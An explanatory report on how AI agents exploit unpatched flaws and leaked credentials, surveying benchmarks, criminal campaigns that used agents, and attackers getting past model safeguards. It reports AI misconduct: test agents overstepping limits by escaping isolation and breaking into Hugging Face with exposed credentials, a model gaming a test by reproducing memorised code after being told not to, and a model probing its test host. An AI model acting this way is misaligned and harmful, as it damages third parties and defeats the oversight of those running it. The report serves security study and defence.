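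*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested the objection by adding AI defenders. Without them, AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the range, and Opus 4.6 was by far the best attacker. The researchers then had Opus 4.6 defend two larger networks. On one, a simulated military intelligence system, the attacker took none of the 15 machines. On the other, a company network, the attacker still got in, but needed three times as long and took 45% fewer machines. The researchers attribute this weaker result to the defending agents' general instructions, which nobody had tailored to the network.

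Delaying an attacker helps only if someone responds in the extra time. If a break-in takes fifteen hours instead of five, staff who arrive in the morning may be able to stop it, but a company gains little if nobody checks its systems until Monday. Hugging Face missed its chance to use such a delay in July, when its alert didn't wake anyone.

The defended tests, published in April 2026, used weaker attackers than the models that later solved Zero Energy. Defending agents have presumably improved too, since they can run on the same models. AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would show whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

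## Tests of whether agents can exploit known flaws

Cyber ranges test a whole break-in, while other tests measure only whether an agent can exploit a single flaw for which the vendor has already released a fix. The target in these narrower tests is much like an unpatched machine, so they are the most direct evidence of whether agents can exploit security debt.

To test whether an agent can exploit a known flaw, researchers take an old version of a program that still has the flaw and run it in an environment with no route to real systems. They hide a random value, called a flag, where an ordinary user can't read it. The agent gets some information about the flaw, a goal, and a limit on time or spending. An agent that submits the right flag must have got past the protection, so software can check the result.

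### Reproducing, exploiting and discovering a flaw

An agent reproduces a flaw by triggering it, for instance by sending the program a file that makes it crash. It exploits the flaw by using it to do something the owner never allowed, such as reading a protected file or running its own code. It discovers a flaw by finding it without being told where to look.

Someone who attacks unpatched machines has little need to discover flaws, because they are already public. The important measure is how often an agent can exploit them using only public information. Reproducing some flaws is nearly the same as exploiting them. In the invented Northgate file server, for example, an agent that triggers the flaw can already read the files, which completes the attack. Flaws in how a program handles memory are usually much harder to exploit, because crashing a program is much easier than controlling it. Epoch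 AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that most measure exploitation.

### What a public description is worth

In April 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is public but that some owners haven't patched. The researchers collected 15 of them and gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 the CVE description of each. It exploited 13, or 87%. The other models they tried and two conventional scanning tools exploited none. When the researchers withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15.

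Both tests used the same model and the same flaws, so the descriptions explain the difference in results. GPT-4 was poor at finding flaws but good at exploiting ones that someone else had found and described. Security debt consists of such flaws. Withholding the descriptions would have stopped this agent almost completely.

With only 15 flaws tested, 13 successes could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 60% to 98%, and one success a rate as high as 32%. The sample is therefore large enough to show a gap between the two conditions, but too small to establish the 87% figure precisely. The flaws also weren't chosen at random, since the researchers needed software they could obtain and run. The security engineer Chris Rohlf objected that the agent could search the web, where exploits for many of these flaws were easy to find. That weakens the evidence that GPT-4 could write exploits.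 It matters less for security debt, since real attackers can search the web too, although an agent that only copies published exploits adds little to what existing scripts can do.

Agents still looked much weaker in late 2025 when tested on a larger set of flaws. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 agents on three flaws, then the best three on 80 disclosed flaws in web software. The agents did reasonably well with flaws in libraries but consistently failed with services that need several components running together. Often an agent ran the exploit code but never triggered the flaw, because it had set up the service wrongly or couldn't get past the login. When the researchers supplied incomplete login information, performance fell by more than a third.

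An attacker would avoid some of this difficulty because the victim's server is already installed and running. The login would still be an obstacle, but a leaked password could remove it. So an agent that couldn't otherwise exploit a flaw might succeed if it had a credential.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of exploitation so far. It contains 898 past flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours to run code that the system should forbid and use it to read the flag.

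An agent can get the correct flag through a flaw other than the intended one, which doesn't count as a success. A second AI agent therefore reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the first one used the intended flaw. On 58 attempts that researchers had also judged, one of the two AI judges agreed with the researchers on all 58 and the other on 56.

| Model | Successes with the intended flaw, out of 898 | Still successful with standard defences on | Flags captured by any route |
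|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 | 11 |

The headline results, 157 and 120, come from targets with standard defences turned off. One such defence places a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to find it. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved, Mythos Preview still solved 45, about 5% of the full set. That is probably closer to what would happen on a modern machine that lacks one patch. A machine that nobody has updated for ten years may also lack some of the defences.

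The last column is more worrying for owners of old software. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 90 by exploiting flaws other than the one the researchers had given them. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first. Less often, it decided the given flaw was unusable and searched for another. Owners who postpone one patch have often postponed others, so an agent told to exploit one flaw may have several to choose from.

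GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task in model fees, including failed tasks. The whole set cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 per success. Breaking into a single small target, such as a dentist's server, might not be worth $260 to an attacker, but the attacker can reuse a working exploit on every machine with the same flaw, which brings the cost of writing it down to 26 cents per machine if there are a thousand of them.

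The two-hour limit held back the stronger models. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the researchers extended the limit to six hours, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first half hour and barely benefited from the four extra hours. The best models also solved different tasks, and all the runs together produced exploits for 239 flaws. An attacker who can afford several models would therefore exploit more flaws than any single row of the table shows.

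### ExploitBench and attacks built from patches

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench from 41 past flaws in V8. Their software checks each attempt for 16 abilities, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker likes, rather than marking it as a success or a failure. V8's main internal defence stays on, and the agent gets the patch for the flaw.

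ExploitBench gives models access to the patch, which real attackers can also study, so it is a good imitation of an attack on someone who is slow to update. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 through 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model gained full control through any of them in the standard set-up. For one flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known ones depended on luck. A flaw counted as exploited if any of six attempts succeeded, so the chance of success on a single attempt was lower than 21 in 41. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the model, but the benchmark's creators checked the transcripts.

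Scores for newer models include credit for partial progress. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 54.4%. NIST measured 32% for Kimi K3. On CyberGym, which tests only whether a model can reproduce a flaw, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The two models are about equally good at reproducing flaws, but Mythos 5, the closed model, is clearly better at turning them into attacks.

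This second ability also appeared later and more suddenly. Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits. Mythos Preview, released about two months later, produced 181.

Lbath and colleagues describe two demonstrations in which models started with the information a real attacker targeting unpatched machines would have. In one, Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. In the other, GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. If criminals can do the same, an owner who takes a week to install a browser update is exposed for most of that week, even if nobody publishes an exploit.

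### Real systems and untrained users

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses real phones, routers, databases and online services with their normal defences on, which are more complex targets than an old program in a sealed container. Nobody plants a flaw or suggests a route of attack. Each challenge has a fixed starting point and a fixed goal, such as reading the messages on a phone, and the agent again proves success with a hidden value.

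Because the designers don't know a solution, they have to estimate each challenge's difficulty beforehand and revise the estimate after seeing how models attack it. They also record partial progress. On one phone, for example, they installed an app whose unique name a browser has no legitimate way to learn. If a model working through the browser mentions the name, it has probably found a new flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

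The results so far are mostly about discovery. On one phone, a model combined several flaws in a new way to reach private information. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. Because these flaws were new, the findings are weak evidence of how well agents exploit security debt. FrontierCyber tests this in separate challenges with old software versions and known flaws. Irregular keeps the results separate because the two kinds of challenge measure different things.

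RAND's exercises focus on the person using the AI rather than the system being attacked. In its first study, chatbots from August 2025 made no statistically significant difference to the results of novices or people with technical training. In the 2026 follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on the same exercises themselves rather than testing novices with it. They concluded from its success that anyone able to install the program could have done the same.

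The conclusion is reasonable for those exercises, since the prompts contained no expertise that a novice would lack. Outside the laboratory, a novice would also have to choose a target, notice when the agent was wrong and decide what to do with the access. Only a new trial with novices could show how much these tasks still hold them back. Meserole asked for more studies of this type in testimony to the US Congress (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026).

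In the follow-up, one model unexpectedly found traces of an earlier attack by a different model and used them to save time and money. This is a small defect in the test, because it made the model's attempt easier than a fresh one. It also suggests that a company that doesn't fully clean up after one intruder makes the next intruder's work cheaper.

### Who can use these abilities

Laboratory tests often use a version of a model that the public can't. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for approved security researchers, which switch off the filters that normally block requests to exploit flaws. When they switched OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. This is encouraging, but the researchers used their ordinary instructions, whereas a criminal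 would try to disguise the purpose. The filters also apply mainly to the most capable models, and the models that solved RAND's exercises were on general sale.

Open-weight models are harder to restrict because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them once they are released. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploitation.

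The safeguards GLM-5.3 does have are weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, so they were comparing a rival's product with their own. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes similar experiences with earlier models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, AISI's testers simply asked again. Anyone with the weights can also often train the refusals away.

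The main protection with open-weight models like these is that they arrive later than closed models of similar ability. Evaluators measure the delay by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and comparing their release dates. AISI used 70 short tasks and its cyber ranges. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used its own evaluations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

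| Source | What it compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on cyber ranges | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on its cyber evaluations | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Many models on twelve security benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented use on real software | 10 to 14 months |

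The last row is an upper limit because a new model counts only after somebody has tried it on real software and published the result. The other estimates range from four to eight months. Veracode found that half the flaws in organisations' own applications are still unfixed after eight months. If only a closed model can exploit a flaw on the day the flaw becomes public, there is a fair chance that it will still be unfixed when a free model can exploit it too. The free model will probably also be cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

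Whether the delay stays this short depends partly on how unusual the closed models of 2026 were. Meserole, who heads an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, told Congress that these models followed a long-standing trend. Epoch AI called them very large leaps above the previous trend, which made it hard to say when open-weight models would catch up. Meserole's examples were a test of general programming and the discovery of flaws, which did improve steadily, whereas Epoch AI's index mostly covers exploitation, and there was also a jump in exploitation in the Firefox experiment.

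GLM-5.3 came out within weeks of Epoch AI's comment. Anthropic counted complete exploits in 12% of its 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos Preview had reached its first partners four months earlier. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models of that level to become widely available in six to twelve months.

### Why scores can mislead

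Many benchmarks are now too easy to rank the best models or reveal their limits. Mythos Preview solved all 40 tasks in Cybench, a widely used benchmark. The co-founder of Armadin, a firm that sells attack testing by AI agents, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. These results still show that the models can do the tasks tested, which matters for security debt because attackers of neglected machines seldom need the hardest techniques.

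Models may also succeed by recalling code they have memorized. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular put flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could reveal the changes. Irregular has seen closed models do this as well. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it, because the model has already memorized the code.

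Memory of training data is a serious problem for a test of discovery, but less so for a test of exploiting known flaws, because an attacker benefits from whatever the model remembers. Still, a model will remember the code of a famous browser much better than that of a booking system with 200 customers, so a high score on famous software may overstate the danger to obscure software. One remedy is to use flaws that became public after the model's training ended. In one such case in ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 turned a crash report into a working exploit, but it failed when the researchers switched the defences on.

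In another test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly output such code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have counted these attempts as successes. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also trying to cheat on a test, ExploitGym.

Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every flaw in their set, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Nobody knows how many, so Mythos Preview's 157 successes, 17% of the set, could be a much larger share of what was possible. Within two hours, it exploited about two thirds of the 239 flaws that were exploited in at least one run. Impossible tasks can also be dangerous. AISI once gave a model one by accident, and the model tried to get into the system running the test, which set off a security alert.

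Agents score higher when testers turn off the target's defences or the model's safeguards, or provide an input that triggers the flaw. They score lower when they have a single attempt, a short time limit or generic instructions. ExploitGym leaves out Windows, iPhones and Android, so its results are less useful to an ordinary company.

### The missing test of leaked credentials

Credentials are a large part of the access at issue here, but ExploitGym and ExploitBench contain no leaked passwords or keys for agents to find and use. Agents do steal credentials in cyber ranges, but that is only one of many steps, and a count of completed steps doesn't show how well they do it.

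Leaked credentials are harder to test than known flaws, partly for legal and ethical reasons. Researchers can copy an old flaw into a laboratory without affecting anyone, but a real leaked password works only on its owner's system, and logging in with it would be a break-in. Demir and colleagues could check that keys on public websites worked, but they couldn't see what a thief would gain. Researchers could use invented credentials instead, but a test with one obvious password would measure almost nothing, because typing in a password takes no skill. The hard part is working out which of thousands of old strings still opens something, and where, and that depends on the disorder of real files. Results are also harder to score. Lbath and colleagues left network configuration out of their survey because it has no check of correctness comparable to the one for software flaws.

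A safe test could use an invented company whose staff, files and accounts exist only inside a sealed network. Its designers would scatter a known number of credentials among ordinary documents. Most would no longer work, some would open empty accounts, and a few would lead to something valuable. The designers could then measure what share of the useful credentials an agent found, what that cost, and how many failed logins it needed, since a real service might lock the account or alert somebody. Running a simple search tool on the same files would show how much the agent added, as it did when Carlini and colleagues searched the Enron emails.

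The most informative comparison would repeat the design of the 2024 GPT-4 study, with credentials in place of descriptions. Researchers would run the same agent on the same network with and without the leaked credentials, then again with a second proof of identity required on every account. FrontierCyber's format would already allow this, because each challenge specifies the agent's starting credentials.

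## Attacks in which people used AI agents

Criminals use agents on strangers' real passwords, which researchers can't do in tests. The main evidence about agents in real attacks comes from records that some criminals left where outsiders could find them and from AI companies' logs of how customers used their models.

### The FortiGate campaign

A firewall controls which traffic can enter a company's network and often handles the logins of employees who work from home. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) is the original account. Amazon's researchers found a server that the attacker had left open to the public, containing attack plans, victims' settings and source code.

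The attacker got into the firewalls by trying commonly reused passwords on the administrators' login pages, which the owners had made reachable from the internet and protected with only a password. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The firewalls' settings contained more passwords and details of the networks behind them. The attacker used these to enter victims' internal networks, and in several organisations copied the login data for every account. In at least one network, the chief administrator's password was either weak or the same as one stored in the firewall. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which Amazon saw as possible preparation for ransomware.

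The attacker used models from at least two AI companies, one to plan the attacks and write most of the tools, and another for advice when stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker sent a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working logins, and asked how to reach the remaining machines. A person still had to carry out the plans, so the AI was less autonomous here than in the campaigns that followed. Amazon concluded that one person or a very small group had produced a set of tools that would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

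The campaign supports the argument about security debt because the owners could have fixed every weakness that let the attacker in. A second login factor would have stopped most of the break-ins. We know less about how much labour the AI saved, since a simple script can also try common passwords on thousands of login pages. AI probably mattered more after the break-ins, when the attacker had to sort hundreds of settings files and work out what each network contained. Amazon's comparison with a larger team is an expert judgement, and nobody has measured the difference.

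According to the attacker's own notes, the attacker repeatedly failed to exploit known flaws, some with CVE numbers from as early as 2019. Some owners had installed the patch or blocked the connection that the attack needed, and some flaws didn't affect the version in use. The attacker concluded that one victim's most important machines were "well-protected". When an exploit failed, the attacker couldn't repair it or think of another route, and usually moved on to an easier network.

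Ordinary repairs were therefore effective against this attacker. They protected the owners who made them more than anyone else, because the attacker could easily move on to other targets. A more capable agent would also overcome some of these failures. The models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range built and repaired their own tools, which this attacker couldn't do. But even a skilled attacker can't exploit a flaw that the owner has already patched.

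### A state group and a novice

Anthropic detected an earlier and more autonomous campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. It attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Claude Code into attacking about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

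The evidence came from Anthropic's records of how the group used its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as using stolen credentials to move further into a network. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work.

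Carlini and colleagues had expected governments to benefit little from agents, but this group apparently found that agents helped a few people attack many organisations. The campaign is good evidence that agents can carry out successive stages of an attack in real networks. It is weaker evidence about security debt, because Anthropic hasn't published how old the weaknesses were or how long the victims could have known about them.

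In June 2026, the research group OALABS described a non-expert attacker who had used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to break into 14 companies. He had installed the agents on a server he had already broken into, and left the logs there. The server's operator found the logs and passed them on for investigation, according to *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex*.

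Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that OALABS analysed more than 1,000 sessions. The attacker's prompts were often vague. Claude looked up the services a target exposed to the internet, identified likely flaws, wrote exploit code and checked that the access worked. The attacker easily got past most of the agents' safeguards. The attacks seem to have relied more on known flaws than on leaked logins, although an agent that writes its own exploits may also find new flaws.

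The case fills a gap left by RAND's follow-up because it involves a novice who broke into actual companies. He was still unskilled at avoiding arrest, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, explains how his logs revealed his identity. We also can't tell from one man's success how many other novices tried this and failed.

In April 2026 the security firm Gambit reported that one person had used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to attack nine Mexican government agencies. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* reports that the attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records.

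### Online shops at $25 each

Gambit later recovered the server of a criminal who was attacking hundreds of online retailers. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs the campaign from that server. The operator ran three open-source agent programs, which did almost all the work. One looked for weaknesses, another broke in, and the third launched the jobs and helped the operator decide what to do with the access.

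Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the operator started 105 attacks, and the agents gained varying levels of access to at least 27 companies. Over the whole campaign, they took at least 600,000 unexpired card records, all from two companies, and put card-stealing code on five companies' websites. The operator typed 1,951 prompts in 260 sessions with the third program, only a few for each target. Most were short instructions in Chinese, such as "read the vulnerability report and start".

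The agents got into most of the companies in different ways. In one case, the agent began with a mistake in the shop's own login page. The shop also stored its one-time login codes in readable form, so its second factor gave no protection. Mistakes like these have no CVE number, and the agent had to discover them. They are still security debt under the broad definition, because the owners could have found them too. The program that looked for weaknesses is a security-testing tool, and any of the shops could have run it on its own website for about the same price.

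Gambit confirmed part of the damage directly, from stolen data on the server and malicious code on the shops' live websites. For the rest, it relied on logs and the agents' own reports, which had proved accurate where Gambit could check them. The firm warns that a few errors are possible. In at least one break-in, the agent destroyed the victim's data while cleaning up, so victims can suffer damage that brings the criminal no money.

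The $25 is the cost of an attempt. According to the operator's own accounts, 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46 each, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31. If the 105 September attacks had the same average cost, they cost about $2,700 in total, or roughly $100 for each company the agents got into. The true figure may be higher, since a scan doesn't necessarily include the break-in that follows.

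Other attackers have reported similar costs, or left records that imply them. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that in October a researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) adds that the hacker had attacked more than 1,200 sites, and that some break-ins cost about $50.

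In November, the security firm SOCRadar found another exposed server. Its operator had attacked payment companies with two of the programs from the retail campaign, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). The operator took 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors, although only 400,250 of the cards were unexpired, and got into a fourth but found no card data. SOCRadar had not seen the cards on sale, so it is unknown whether the operator made any money.

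The DFIR Report (2026) describes an AI-assisted operation that scanned millions of machines for a single known flaw and confirmed more than 900 break-ins. The operator then sorted the victims by value and concentrated on financial, cryptocurrency and retail companies.

| Campaign | Targets tried | Successful | Share | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for one known flaw (The DFIR Report) | Millions | More than 900 | Under 0.1% | Not published |
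| Company websites, October (Beinsure, Claims Journal) | More than 1,200 | More than 100 | About 8% | A few dollars |
| Payment companies, November (ThreatRoundup) | 26 | At least 4 | At least 15% | About $3 |
| Online retailers, September (Sela) | 105 | At least 27 | At least 26% | About $25 |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because each source counts success differently and the attackers may have picked promising targets. Still, an agent that tries many routes into each website evidently succeeds far more often than a scan for one flaw. At the October price of about $50 per successful break-in, even a dentist's server would be worth attacking if the criminal could sell the data at little cost.

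Some criminals also reach many companies through one supplier. In September Anthropic reported that attackers had taken data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software provider, with agents doing nearly all the work. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, concludes that cheaper labour makes smaller companies worth an attacker's time, which also follows from the break-even rule.

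### Stolen keys that pay for the next attack

In September 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that a criminal group had used a system of several agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, calling it a mass exploitation campaign. His description suggests that the group got in through software flaws and took the credentials once inside. CISA's shortest repair deadline is three days, more than twelve times as long as the operation took.

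A larger theft followed in November. *React2Keys*, published by the security firm CloudSEK on 30 November, reports that the attackers took more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other credentials from over 19,000 servers, linked to at least 400 organisations. CloudSEK had gained access to the attackers' systems and recovered a log of 1.9 million lines and a folder of results for each victim. The press reports of 1 December were based on this research. *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* (Faisal, 2026) dates the thefts to 9–19 November.

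The attackers got in through React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) reports that CISA had listed the flaw as exploited since December 2025 and that exploits were easy to find. The owners therefore had about eleven months to install the patch, which makes this the clearest case of an attack on security debt. The attackers also left behind a key of their own, so patching the server now may not lock them out.

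How much the AI contributed is less certain. CloudSEK calls the campaign AI-powered, but ordinary software can exploit one flaw on thousands of similar servers. Cybersecurity Dive describes an earlier automated campaign that used the same flaw. Cisco found that the criminals in that campaign had used credential-harvesting software and a web page for browsing what it collected. The coverage attributes none of the work to an AI agent.

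The attackers in the November campaign tested the credentials they collected and stockpiled the valuable ones, Arghire (2026) reports in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*. CloudSEK found that they were using stolen keys to AI and cloud services to get computing power for further attacks. Victims paid for most of the campaign, Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. Google has also seen intruders use victims' cloud accounts to run AI models.

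Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used up $600,000 of AI credits. It also describes other attackers who used agents to try credential stuffing and other attacks against METR, and who may have been looking for access to advanced models. Okta, which sells login software, mentions two more cases, with losses of nearly $1 million and $25,000.

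At $25 a target, $600,000 would pay for about 24,000 attacks like those on the retailers. Thieves can also resell stolen credits or use them for ordinary work, so not all of the money goes into new attacks. But the loop doesn't need much to keep going. It pays for itself if

average value of AI credit stolen per break-in > average cost of a break-in.

At the October price, the right-hand side is about $50. Most break-ins may yield no AI key, but one key worth $600,000 would cover the cost of 12,000 break-ins.

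Key owners can weaken this loop without fixing any software. If a company limits a key to $100 a day and cancels it two days after a theft, the thief can spend at most $200. Okta reports that some AI providers already detect abuse, log the user out and remove the stored payment card.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat that the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. The score ranks how worrying the misuse was and doesn't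 predict whether an attack would succeed.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this. If Anthropic recognised more of the serious attackers, their share of the banned accounts would rise even if attackers in general hadn't changed. The researchers also saw requests shift from writing malware and phishing messages towards searching for accounts inside networks and copying data automatically. That shift could reflect a real change in behaviour or a change in whom the company catches.

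Of the 832 accounts, 54 (6.5%) used the model to move from one machine to another inside a network, while 560 (67%) used it to develop malware. Most of the accounts (80%) had misused Claude Code, so these attackers had a tool that could act for them but used it mainly to prepare attacks.

The 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that difference may come from how the researchers designed the score, which includes how much the model contributed and how much harm could follow. The espionage group scored the maximum of 100, although it used only about 30 techniques, a number similar to that used by each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It had built software around Claude that let the model carry out many stages of an attack without waiting for a person.

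The 6.5% figure probably underestimates what attackers do now. The study ended in March 2026, before the retail campaign and before the models that finished AISI's ranges. An AI company can also see only what happens on its own models. The operator who attacked the retailers used Claude Opus 4.6 to coordinate the work but a DeepSeek model for many of the break-ins, so much of the movement inside those networks would not appear in Anthropic's records. The FortiGate attacker also divided the work between providers.

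### Which attackers get caught

All these cases became public because somebody could see what the attacker was doing. Amazon, Gambit, SOCRadar and OALABS read files that attackers had failed to protect, while Anthropic was monitoring its own customers. The cases therefore overrepresent careless attackers and users of monitored services. This bias also affects the most reassuring finding, that the FortiGate attacker failed against patched machines. The same attacker left a server open, and lack of skill may explain both failures. Attackers whom nobody has caught may fail less often.

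Monitored models also refuse some requests. The operator in the retail campaign went back to Claude Opus 4.6 after newer models refused to help. A privately run open-weight model avoids both the refusals and the monitoring. Google suspects that a Chinese espionage group has run one on computers in victims' cloud accounts. The security firm Check Point considers such set-ups "more aspirational than practical" for most attackers, and its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) finds that attackers still usually use commercial models, sometimes through stolen credentials. That may be right, but such a judgement relies on studying incidents, and private models are the hardest to notice in them.

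Other biases make agents look more important than they are. Campaigns that achieve nothing rarely get a write-up, and security firms attract customers by describing new dangers. A researcher who finds AI-written code on a criminal's server may credit the AI with an attack that an older script could have managed. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to the share of break-ins that involve agents. To estimate that share, investigators would need to choose a sample of break-ins without regard to whether AI was involved, then check each one for signs of it. They would still miss some agents, because a victim's logs may look the same whether a person or an agent entered the commands.

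## Agents that used exposed credentials without being told to

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. They started with credentials that some of the site's users had exposed publicly.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with more safeguards, accounted for less of it.

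### From a missing file to Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had used strangers' credentials two months before the July attack, during training on ordinary tasks. On 13 May, an agent that was allowed internet access was looking for a protein data file it needed for its task. It guessed that the file came from Hugging Face and searched there with a user's credential that was already public. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed credentials and used them to create a repository and then a small program that relayed web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that these incidents led to the July attack, but they show that agents were already using credentials they found when a task got difficult.

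On 8 July, agents taking ExploitGym left the environment that was supposed to isolate them and reached the public internet. The next day, an agent found a leaked login for someone's account at a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name. Agents stored stolen data and attack files in that account until 13 July.

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. They belonged to users and gave read and write access to their accounts. The agent posted them on a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, where agents working on other tasks could copy them without repeating the search.

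A day later the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off, they had run code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, databases, internal network and staff messaging. They altered one private code repository, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

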